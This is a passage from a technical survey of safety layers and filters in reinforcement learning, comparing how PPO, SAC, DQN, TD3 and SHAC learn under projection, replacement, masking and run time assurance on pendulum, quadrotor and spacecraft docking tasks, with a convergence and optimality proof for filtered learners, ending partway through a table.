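PPO weights each recorded action by the ratio $\rho$. Suppose the old policy proposes torques close to 8 and almost never 5, and the layer projects them all to 5. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ then gives every action in the batch a tiny probability, so a slight shift in the policy changes $\rho$ enormously. PPO stops counting improvements once $\rho$ passes a limit, which was 1.1 in the quadrotor experiments below.

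The off-policy learners in the benchmark do not use this ratio, so they avoid the problem.

Krasowski and colleagues report an argument by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) that Q-learning does not need information about the correction when it trains on the naive tuple. It can learn the value of proposing 8 without a record that the layer changed it to 5. For policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, Gros and colleagues argue that the gradient must include the projection for learning to be stable.

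The argument looks weaker for PPO than for methods that compute how the return changes with the action. PPO can estimate its gradient from the probabilities of the actions it proposes and the returns that follow, so the layer can be treated as part of the environment for this estimate. Krasowski and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gradient needs correcting in practice or a penalty is enough.

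### The benchmark and its averages

The benchmark covered TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. Krasowski and colleagues trained every combination of learner, layer and applicable tuple with ten seeds. In one task, the agent balanced a pendulum. In the other, it controlled the thrust and tilt of a simulated four-rotor drone, or quadrotor, to keep it hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the layers used the same invariant set to define what counted as safe.

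No agent with a layer violated the constraint, as expected from the proof. Agents without a layer still violated it during training after their performance had levelled off.

The main comparisons average results over all five learners on the quadrotor, the harder task. With the naive tuple, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and needed fewer interventions. Adding a constant penalty to the reward whenever the layer intervened gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty where possible. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

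### What each learner contributed

The appendix gives results for each learner from 30 test episodes on the quadrotor. Rewards are negative, and closer to zero is better. These are the results with the naive tuple.

| Learner | Replacement: reward | Replacement: intervention rate | Projection: reward | Projection: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
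| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |
| DQN | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% |
| Average | −0.18 | 8% | −0.24 | 37% |

Replacement did better than projection on average and for every learner except continuous PPO, though most of the difference between their averages comes from discrete PPO. Masking varied even more across learners. It was the best of these layers for TD3 (−0.16) and the worst for continuous PPO (−0.43) and DQN (−0.15). Choosing replacement for its average would work well for SAC and discrete PPO and slightly less well for TD3.

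Projection also led to more interventions for every learner. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this is likely because an action on the edge of the safe set tends to take the system to a state with few safe actions. After several corrections in a row, the agent has hardly any safe actions left.

The choice of tuple shows a much clearer interaction. The next table gives the reward with random replacement, followed by the intervention rate.

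| Learner | Naive | Penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |

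Averaged over the learners, switching from the naive tuple to the safe action tuple lowered the reward from −0.18 to −0.25. Nearly all of this loss came from PPO. SAC did equally well with either tuple, TD3 gained 0.01 and DQN lost 0.02. Both versions of PPO learned policies that never violated the constraint, but only with the layer correcting them on more than four steps in five.

The benefit of the penalty also comes mainly from PPO. Continuous PPO gained 0.11 and discrete PPO 0.02, while TD3, SAC and DQN gained nothing. Two of the five results in the average are from PPO, so a benchmark with different learners could have led to a different general recommendation.

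With projection, TD3, SAC and DQN again did slightly better with the safe action tuple than with the naive one, while PPO again did worse. Continuous PPO fell from −0.31 to −0.44 and discrete PPO from −0.34 to −0.44.

Most combinations scored about −0.1 or better on the pendulum, which was too easy to separate them. The exception was PPO with projection and the safe action tuple, which scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones. PPO with random replacement and the same tuple did fine. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the safe action tuple harms replacement more than projection because replacement moves the action further from what the policy would have chosen. But with PPO on the pendulum, projection did worse with the tuple than replacement did, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

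It is less certain how much the layer itself improved learning. In the test episodes without a layer, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of at least 94%. Discrete PPO scored −0.11 with no violations, so it had nothing to gain from a layer, and projection made its score three times worse. At face value, TD3 and SAC gained most, about 0.7 each with replacement. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the training results, in which TD3 converged fastest of the learners without a layer. The comparisons between layers and tuples do not depend on these figures.

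Each learner also had different settings, which weakens comparisons between learners. On the quadrotor, the discount factor was 0.98 for TD3 and SAC, 0.999 for PPO and 0.99999 for DQN. Comparisons across a row of the tables hold these settings constant, so PPO's trouble with the safe action tuple is the firmest result. It also agrees with what Hamilton and colleagues found for PPO on their pendulum task.

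### A mask when the agent cannot see everything

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that have to act without full knowledge of their state, unlike the quadrotor agent, which knew its exact position. The safety layer tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states. For instance, if a robot might be in any of three cells and moving south from one of them leads into a trap, the layer forbids moving south.

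Computing this layer requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or rewards, because whether an agent can be certain of avoiding a trap depends only on what could happen. The agent is also guaranteed to reach the goal eventually if it keeps trying every allowed action, but the guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes.

Carr and colleagues combined the layer with REINFORCE, DQN, PPO, SAC and double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. They attached it through a masking function that their software library already provided, and used a version of SAC for discrete actions. They tested it on six gridworld tasks with rare rewards, such as reaching an exit through a maze of traps or escaping a faster robot.

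The layer helped REINFORCE most clearly. Carr and colleagues report that it greatly sped up REINFORCE's learning, whereas DQN and double DQN struggled to reach the best policy even with the layer on. They suggest that the DQN learners may have had too little data to use the information about possible states.

Their settings support this explanation and add another. On most tasks, REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, or up to 500,000 steps in total, while the other learners had 100,000. The list of settings also gives no activation function for the DQN network. If the list is complete, the network is a linear function of its inputs, which is too simple for many tasks. The ranking of learners may therefore depend as much on the set-up as on how well each algorithm suits a mask.

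The layer helped mainly by preventing episodes from ending early. In the maze, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the layer but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. In the escape task, the layer raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit only from about 1% to 8%, and REINFORCE barely improved. In a refuelling task with very short episodes, the agent did worse with the layer because it was made to turn back to recharge, whereas the unprotected agent headed for the goal at the risk of running out of fuel.

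Carr and colleagues also measured how much the agent depended on the layer by switching it off after the first 1,000 episodes and letting REINFORCE continue to learn. In one version they switched it off at once, and in another they gradually lowered the probability of applying it. The table shows violations averaged over the six tasks, counting at most one per episode.

| Use of the layer | Violations during training (5,000 episodes) | Violations after training |
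|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

After the layer was suddenly switched off, the agent violated the constraint in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. Phasing the layer out nearly eliminated the problem, because the agent experienced the consequences of its unsafe choices a few at a time. These results are only for REINFORCE, so PPO and DQN may not lose their dependence on the layer in the same way.

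### The same shield attached to PPO and DQN

A layer can also intervene in the learner's update as well as in its actions. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a shield that estimates the probability that each action is safe and adjusts the policy accordingly:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

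Here $P(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the average safety of the policy's actions in state $s$. If every action were either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the shield's formula would reduce to the masking formula. With probabilities in between, the shield makes risky actions rarer but still permits them, so it cannot guarantee safety at each step.

For PPO, the shield enters the learning process in two ways. The learner calculates its gradient for the adjusted policy $\pi^+$, and its objective includes a penalty for unsafe policies. DQN has no policy gradient to modify, so Chatterji and Acar could add only the penalty. Their version minimises

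$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \alpha \log P(\text{safe} \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Chatterji and Acar tested PPO and DQN with and without the shield in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart and should stay in the middle half of the track. PPO without the shield reached an average safety of about 0.88, as measured by the shield's own probabilities. With the shield, it was almost perfectly safe within ten training episodes. DQN's safety was generally above 0.9 with or without the shield, with no significant difference between the two. Chatterji and Acar attribute the contrast to the extra route by which safety information reaches PPO. The DQN agents did earn more reward.

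The formula for $\pi^+$ may also explain why the shield had little effect on DQN. When a DQN policy puts all its probability on one action, $P(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the probability that this action is safe. The fraction then equals 1, so the shield leaves the choice unchanged unless the action is certainly unsafe. This cannot be the full explanation, because the shield also had little effect on DQN agents that chose their actions more randomly.

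The contrast disappeared in Centipede, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to continue or stop. Shielded PPO and shielded DQN both earned exactly 100.5 points with perfect safety, while their unshielded versions averaged about 42 and 35. But the shield ruled out stopping altogether, and all learners behave identically when only one action is allowed. The result therefore shows that the shield works, but almost nothing about how it affects learning.

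### Safeguards that block the gradient

For some learners, the shape of the correction matters as much as the place where it enters. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO and SAC with SHAC, or short-horizon actor-critic. SHAC trains in a simulator that can calculate directly how a small change in an action would change the reward. It passes this information back to the policy through the safety layer, much as Gros and colleagues recommend for policy gradients:

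$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde a}\,\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a}.$$

Projection can make this product zero. In the motor example, proposals of 8 and 8.1 both become 5, so a small change in the proposal doesn't change the action, and SHAC gets no gradient toward smaller proposals. With more than one action dimension, projection removes only the part of the gradient that points directly toward the safe set.

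Walter and colleagues also tested a ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set. For the motor, it works like the continuous mask above and turns 8 into 4. A change of 0.1 in the proposal still changes the torque by 0.05, so SHAC gets a weaker gradient instead of none.

For PPO and SAC, the researchers placed the safeguards after the policy's output and did not pass the correction to the learner. They did this because both algorithms use the probability of the chosen action, which a correction inside the policy would disturb. They ran each combination with ten seeds. The tasks were a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives average returns, and values closer to zero are again better.

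| Task | Learner | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy system | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy system | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
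| Energy system | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

On the pendulum, the same safeguards greatly helped PPO and severely hurt SAC. On the energy system, the ray mask helped SAC and severely hurt PPO, while projection hurt SAC and helped PPO slightly. That slight benefit may not be real, because the averages leave out runs that never converged, including three of the ten for PPO with projection on the energy system. The large reversals are much harder to attribute to the missing runs.

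Walter and colleagues think that PPO gained on the balancing tasks because staying safe and earning reward are nearly the same there, so the safeguard steered exploration in a useful direction. SHAC did worse with projection, as expected. Its return on the quadrotor was less than half as good, and two of its ten pendulum runs got stuck, compared with one without a safeguard. Adding a penalty for the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restored a gradient towards the safe set, and SHAC then did about as well as it had without a safeguard. On the pendulum, projection made training four to five times slower, and the ray mask made it seven to ten times slower.

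SAC's collapse on the pendulum is the most puzzling result. It reached nearly the best possible performance by the first evaluation, then got steadily worse as the errors in its value estimates grew without limit. Walter and colleagues attribute the collapse to SAC's reliance on action probabilities. Yet in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, SAC with projection and the naive tuple had no difficulty on a similar pendulum task. Walter and colleagues tuned each learner's settings without a safeguard and kept those settings when they added one, so the collapse may have come from the settings rather than a general incompatibility between SAC and projection.

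## Run time assurance tested with PPO and SAC

Aerospace engineers usually call a safety layer run time assurance, or RTA. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G. The jet then dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system that can take over in such an emergency should work no matter who or what was flying. One reason to use RTA, according to *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023), is that engineers can design it "completely independent of the primary controller".

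Hamilton and colleagues studied how run time assurance works when the primary controller is still learning. They trained PPO and SAC on the pendulum and two spacecraft docking tasks, with four kinds of assurance layer.

### Four kinds of layer

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another one. It docks if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, and crashes if it arrives faster. One version of the task takes place in a plane (2D) and the other in full space (3D). On the way, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls with the distance $d$:

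$$v \le 0.2 + 0.002054\,d.$$

The speed limit is 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. Because 0.24 is slightly too fast for docking, an agent can obey the limit all the way and still crash.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) sorts layers by how they detect danger and how they respond to it. An explicit layer uses a formula for the set of safe states, which engineers work out in advance. An implicit layer instead simulates the proposed action followed by a backup controller, as the pendulum layer does. This takes more computation, but engineers don't have to find a formula that is safe without being far too cautious.

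As for the response, a simplex layer hands control to the backup controller, which makes it a replacing layer. An active set-invariance filter, or ASIF, is a projecting layer that uses a barrier constraint to define which actions are safe. For the speed limit, the constraint concerns the remaining margin,

$$h = 0.2 + 0.002054\,d - v.$$

When $h$ reaches 0, the spacecraft is exactly at the limit, and the constraint rules out any thrust that would make $h$ fall further.

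The two distinctions give four kinds of layer, which intervene at very different rates. Some PPO agents trained without a layer learned to fly almost entirely within the limit, breaking it on about one step per 2D episode. When Hamilton and colleagues added an explicit simplex layer to such agents, it intervened on about one step per episode. An explicit ASIF intervened on about 135 of 794 steps with a similar group of agents. It starts to steer agents away before they reach the limit, so a high intervention rate does not always mean that an agent is reckless.

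### Five ways to train

Hamilton and colleagues compared five training configurations:

- no layer and no safety penalty
- no layer, with a penalty for each violation
- the layer on, with the proposed action recorded
- the layer on, with the proposed action recorded and a penalty for each intervention
- the layer on, with the executed action recorded

The three configurations with a layer correspond to the naive, adaption penalty and safe action tuples in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

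The two docking tasks, four layers, five configurations and two learners make 80 combinations. The pendulum adds eight, because it was tested with only an implicit simplex layer and without the violation penalty. The study used ten seeds for each of the 88 combinations, producing 880 agents.

This count includes four groups of agents trained without a layer, because Hamilton and colleagues trained a new group for each of the four layers. These groups should differ only by chance. Without a penalty, PPO's success rates in 2D docking were 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% in the four groups. Averages over ten seeds can evidently differ by more than 25 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the layer.

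### Switching the layer off

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether the docking agents depended on the layer by running each trained policy with the layer on and with it off, as they had for the pendulum. The table shows PPO's results with the implicit simplex layer. The last column gives the number of steps per episode on which the agent broke the speed limit with the layer off.

| Task | Training | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Violations, layer off |
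|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No layer | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| 2D | No layer, violation penalty | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| 2D | Layer, proposed action | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D | Layer, intervention penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D | Layer, executed action | 2% | 0% | 90 |
| 3D | No layer | 35% | 27% | 149 |
| 3D | No layer, violation penalty | 81% | 79% | 1 |
| 3D | Layer, proposed action | 50% | 44% | 152 |
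| 3D | Layer, intervention penalty | 89% | 92% | 1 |
| 3D | Layer, executed action | 3% | 0% | 15 |

In 2D, agents trained with the run time assurance layer but no intervention penalty seem to depend strongly on the layer. Without it, their success rate fell from 92% to 34%, and they broke the speed limit on 148 of an average 176 steps. In 3D, agents trained with an intervention penalty did as well without the layer as with it.

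But the 2D agents that never trained with a layer show nearly the same drop, from 73% to 27%. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents trained with RTA, so these agents could not have formed it. The on/off test shows that a policy needs the layer, but not that training with the layer caused that need. Comparing the two groups with the layer off is a better test of the cause. The agents trained with the layer docked in 34% of episodes and those trained without it in 27%, so training with the layer did them no visible harm.

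Both groups broke the speed limit because their training reward did not penalise speeding. When Hamilton and colleagues penalised violations and used no layer, PPO docked in 93% of the 2D episodes and broke the limit on about one step. They conclude that a good reward function generally matters more than safe exploration.

Comparing only success rates can also miss unsafe behaviour. With the explicit simplex layer in 2D and no penalty, PPO docked in 85% of episodes with the layer on and 83% with it off. But with the layer off, the agents broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps, so the similar success rates do not show that they were independent of the layer.

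Hamilton and colleagues also say that whether an agent becomes dependent is a matter of which seed it gets. As evidence, they point to the larger standard deviations in the results without the layer. For success rates, this evidence is empty. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation follows from the mean. A success rate of 34% gives

$$\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66} \approx 0.47,$$

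which is the figure they report. It would be 0.47 if every agent docked in a third of its episodes, and also if a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. The seed may well matter, but showing it would take a separate success rate for each agent.

### Speeding with the layer on

The study reports interventions when the layer is on, but it reports violations only when the layer is off. This leaves open whether the layers enforced the speed limit, and the returns suggest that some did not.

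The test returns include a penalty of at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. Everything else in the reward function can lower the return by only about 3 points per episode. The 3D agents trained with the implicit simplex layer and no penalty had an average return of −33 when tested with the layer on, so they must have broken the limit on many steps despite the layer. The explicit simplex layer in 2D has the same problem, with a return of −23. But with the implicit simplex layer in 2D, the return was 2.0, about what an agent would earn by docking within the limit.

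The intervention penalty may have worked in 3D but not in 2D because the 3D layer let agents speed at times. Each intervention deducted only 0.001 points, while docking earned 1. The 2D agents triggered about 108 interventions per episode and lost only 0.11 points for them, so they had little reason to change. The configurations with an intervention penalty also deducted at least 0.1 points for each step of speeding, which is at least a hundred times the penalty for an intervention. The 3D agents would have received this larger penalty whenever their layer let them speed, and they may have learned to obey the limit as a result.

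The implicit ASIF in 3D had the opposite problem and overrode almost every action. PPO agents trained with a violation penalty but no layer docked in 80% of episodes when tested without the layer and in 3% with it on. Because the layer controlled the spacecraft regardless of the policy, the three groups trained with it had the same average return to four decimal places when it was on, whichever action their training had recorded.

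### Whether PPO gains more than SAC

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning benefits more from RTA than off-policy learning does. They argue that this is because PPO relies heavily on its current policy, so a layer that guides the agent towards success helps the policy improve. SAC gives more weight to exploring unfamiliar actions, and the layer prevents it from learning the effects of unsafe ones.

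If PPO does benefit, agents trained with a layer should do better than agents trained without one. The next table compares their success rates with the layer off. All the agents trained with a safety penalty, which was for violations if they had no layer and for interventions if they had one.

| Layer | 2D, trained without | 2D, trained with | 3D, trained without | 3D, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
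| Explicit simplex | 68% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| Explicit ASIF | 69% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 93% | 46% | 79% | 92% |
| Implicit ASIF | 76% | 77% | 80% | 0% |

The agents trained without a layer are again four repeats of the same experiment, and in 2D their success rates range from 68% to 93%. PPO's gains from a layer are all too small to distinguish from this variation. The layer made a large difference in only two cases, the implicit simplex layer in 2D and the implicit ASIF in 3D, and PPO did worse in both. Hamilton and colleagues base their case for a benefit more on the training curves, in which PPO often improved sooner with a layer. They rank the violation penalty without a layer as the most effective configuration, and recommend the layer with an intervention penalty if exploration has to be safe.

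SAC succeeded too rarely on the docking tasks to allow much comparison. In 2D, it docked in at most 6% of episodes under any configuration, with the layer on or off. In 3D, its best success rate with either explicit layer or the implicit simplex layer was 11%. Hamilton and colleagues say SAC struggled partly because the tasks' designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind.

SAC's settings may explain this. Hamilton and colleagues weighted its bonus for randomness by 0.2. With two thrust directions that each range from −1 to 1, a completely random policy earns a bonus of $0.2 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.28, on every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a long random flight is worth up to 28 points, while docking earns 1 point and ends the episode. SAC therefore had more to gain from continuing to fly than from docking, and its 2D episodes with the layer on did last more than 900 of the possible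 1,000 steps on average. The listed settings also give SAC a value network that cannot output negative numbers, although many docking returns are negative. Because SAC never mastered the task, its results cannot show whether the layer would have helped it.

Both learners succeeded on the pendulum, but with very different settings. PPO trained for 400,000 steps and SAC for 16,000. PPO's discount factor of 0 is probably not a misprint, because *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022) gives the same value. Neither learner had a noticeably higher return after training with the layer.

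The most reliable comparison is still between recording the proposed action and recording the executed action within PPO. Recording the executed action had already harmed PPO, but not SAC, on the pendulum. The docking tasks add eight more tests of PPO with executed actions recorded, and in all of them it docked in 3% of episodes or fewer. In 2D with the explicit simplex layer, its proposals differed from the executed actions by an average of 12.8, although thrust could range only from −1 to 1. When the proposed action was recorded, the average difference was 0.9. With only executed actions in its training data, PPO apparently had no training signal to bring its proposals back into range.

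These nine results agree with what Krasowski and colleagues found for PPO. This study has less evidence that SAC tolerates executed actions, because it tested this only on the pendulum.

### DQN and SAC succeed where PPO fails

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about on-policy learning. Their agents choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals reduce communication but give the agent less chance to correct a mistake. On the pendulum, the interval could range from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds. A simplex layer predicted the next state and, if the pendulum was about to tilt too far, switched to a backup controller and the shortest interval.

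DQN achieved an average interval of 0.397 seconds and SAC 0.379 seconds, but PPO's best was about 0.09 seconds. Some PPO runs stayed at the shortest interval and never triggered the layer. Others tried longer intervals, and the layer intervened on 45% to 80% of steps. Haroon and colleagues call their method "algorithm-agnostic in principle" but say that in practice it requires an off-policy learner.

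They attributed this to the rewards. The agent lost 100 points for each intervention and 1,000 for a violation that ended the episode. With the setting that gave DQN its best result, an ordinary step could earn at most 12. DQN and SAC can replay a rare, large penalty many times, while PPO soon discards it. Hamilton and colleagues deducted only 1 point per intervention on their pendulum, where a step earned up to 5. The two studies' results may therefore differ because of the size of the penalty, but neither study varied it.

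Haroon and colleagues used three seeds for DQN and one for SAC, which is too few to rank the two. PPO's failure is less likely to be bad luck, since it occurred at all 11 settings they tried for the value of longer intervals.

### Training for a layer that stays on

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the penalty. They trained PPO to fly a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, along a figure-eight path. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so an agent that followed the path perfectly would break the constraint. Their safety filter planned 20 steps ahead and changed the proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe route available.

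They say an on-policy learner must store the proposed action, but an off-policy learner can instead store the executed action and treat the layer as an expert to learn from. This advice fits the PPO results above, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested only PPO, so their claim that the method suits any learner is supported only by their argument.

The agents trained with the layer started each episode in a state that the layer could keep safe. Each correction also reduced their reward by $\alpha$ times its squared size. The table shows average returns in simulation over five seeds, out of a possible 250.

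| Training | Return, layer on | Return, layer off |
|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No layer, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Layer, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 | 11 |
| Layer, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 |
| Layer, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 |
| Layer, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 | 202 |

With the layer on, the agents trained with it at $\alpha = 1$ had the highest return. They also learned much faster than the agents trained without it. But when the layer was turned off, their return fell from 214 to 31. This shows dependence on the layer more clearly than the docking tasks did, because here the agents trained with the layer did worse without it than agents that had never trained with one.

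Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that dependence is not a problem if the layer stays on after training, which they assume it will. On that assumption, they are right to judge the agents by their returns with the layer on. Training with the layer also has an advantage, because the agents get used to its corrections. Agents trained without a layer or a penalty lost 22 points when the researchers added a layer.

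The assumption matters more in some tasks than in others. Hamilton's dissertation notes that dependence is not a concern in the pendulum task, where the best behaviour stays well inside the safe range. In docking, the fastest safe approach runs along the speed limit, so the agent constantly meets the boundary. In the figure-eight task, good tracking also pushes the drone against the edge of the permitted region.

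A larger penalty would also have partly protected against losing the layer, with little loss of return while the layer was on. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 lowered the average return by about 3 points with the layer on and raised it from 31 to 211 with the layer off, although the results without the layer varied widely. Every group of agents still broke the constraints when the layer was off, though less often with a larger penalty.

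The layer did not prevent every violation during training either. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allowed but discouraged slight violations of the constraints so that the layer's calculation always had a solution. Violations occurred on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% without a layer or a penalty. There were no violations in the simulated tests with the layer on.

They then flew the trained policies on a real Crazyflie, five times each with the layer on. The best policy trained with the layer had a return of 316 out of a possible 375. Policies trained without the layer scored 264 when trained with no penalty for violations and 312 when trained with one. As in the docking tasks, the penalty gave most of the benefit of training with the layer.

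## A proof for any learner, and filters that make mistakes

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues judged their drone policies with the safety layer on because they expected it to stay on after training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption about the layer, which they call a safety filter. They prove that, with an ideal filter, a learner can do as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety constraint, and that any learner that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter on. They wanted to correct a common belief that filtering an agent's actions must limit what it can achieve.

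### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues start from a safety-critical MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an added set of failure states $\mathcal{F}$. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

$$\Pr[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t] = 1.$$

This is stricter than the usual constrained MDP, which limits the expected total cost of violations and so permits rare ones.

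In some states outside $\mathcal{F}$, failure can no longer be avoided, as when the car is speeding towards a wall ten metres away. The theorem therefore uses $\Omega^*$, the largest set of safe states in which some policy can keep the system forever. From any other state, every policy has some chance of eventually failing. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$. $\Omega^*$ includes every state from which some policy can keep the system safe forever, whereas the invariant sets of Krasowski and colleagues could leave some of these states out.

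A perfect filter $\phi(s,a)$ turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The filtered MDP treats this filter as part of the environment:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

Koenighofer and colleagues base their convergence argument on this idea. Oh and colleagues add that the best policy in the filtered MDP, run through the filter, is also the best safe policy for the original task.

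### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$ and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time. The proof has three steps.

1. The system never leaves $\Omega^*$, by the same induction as for verified action filters.
2. The learner converges. The filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so a convergence proof for such MDPs covers it too.
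3. The best return is the same in the filtered MDP and the safety-critical MDP, because the optimal values satisfy the same equation in both.

The third step is the new one. In the filtered MDP, the optimal values satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\},$$

and in the safety-critical MDP they satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

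The filter maps the full set of actions onto exactly the safe set, so both maxima are taken over the same executed actions. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution. Therefore, if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered MDP, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return.

Suppose that in some state torques of −5, 0, 5 and 10 are worth 2, 4, 7 and 9, and that the filter replaces 10, which is unsafe, with 5. Proposing each of the four torques is then worth 2, 4, 7 and 7, so the learner can still get 7, the highest value of any safe torque. If the filter also replaced 5, which is safe, with 0, the most any learner could get would be 4. The optimality result therefore requires a filter that never blocks a safe action, but the safety result holds even if the filter sometimes does.

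In this example, proposals of 5 and 10 tie at 7, so an optimal policy may keep proposing 10 forever. The theorem can hold even when the policy depends completely on the filter, and Oh and colleagues tell designers to use the same filter during and after training.

The theorem also depends on the learning algorithm converging, so the conditions of the original convergence proof, such as suitable learning rates and enough exploration, must still hold with the filter on. Oh and colleagues' examples include Q-learning with a table and soft policy iteration, the idealised procedure behind SAC. Convergence proofs for such methods do not generally extend to deep neural networks. Soft policy iteration also maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, so with a fixed bonus it can still converge to a policy that falls short of the highest return.

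The assumption of fixed dynamics fails when an opponent is also learning. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that the single-agent guarantee does not carry over directly to competitive games, and they prove a version for two players. If both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when players are restricted to safe policies. A player who could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game could make the same switch in the filtered game, because the filter would not change that policy's actions. The guarantee does not cover an opponent who is willing to break the safety rules.

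### Why Q-learning can still ignore a filter

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning ignores overrides, yet Oh and colleagues include it among the learners that find the best policy with a filter on. Both results are correct because they assume different training data. In the proof by Oh and colleagues, the learner records the action it proposed, together with the reward and next state produced by the action executed after filtering. In the modified-action decision process of Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning records the executed action instead of the proposed one.

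The earlier example shows the difference. The agent chooses between a detour worth 7 and a corridor that leads to two actions, fast (worth 10) and slow (worth 5). If the filter replaces fast with slow and the discount factor is 0.9, the corridor is really worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the agent should take the detour. The table shows what Q-learning learns.

| Recorded action | Learned value of "fast" | Learned value of the corridor | Choice |
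|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 5 | 4.5 | Detour |
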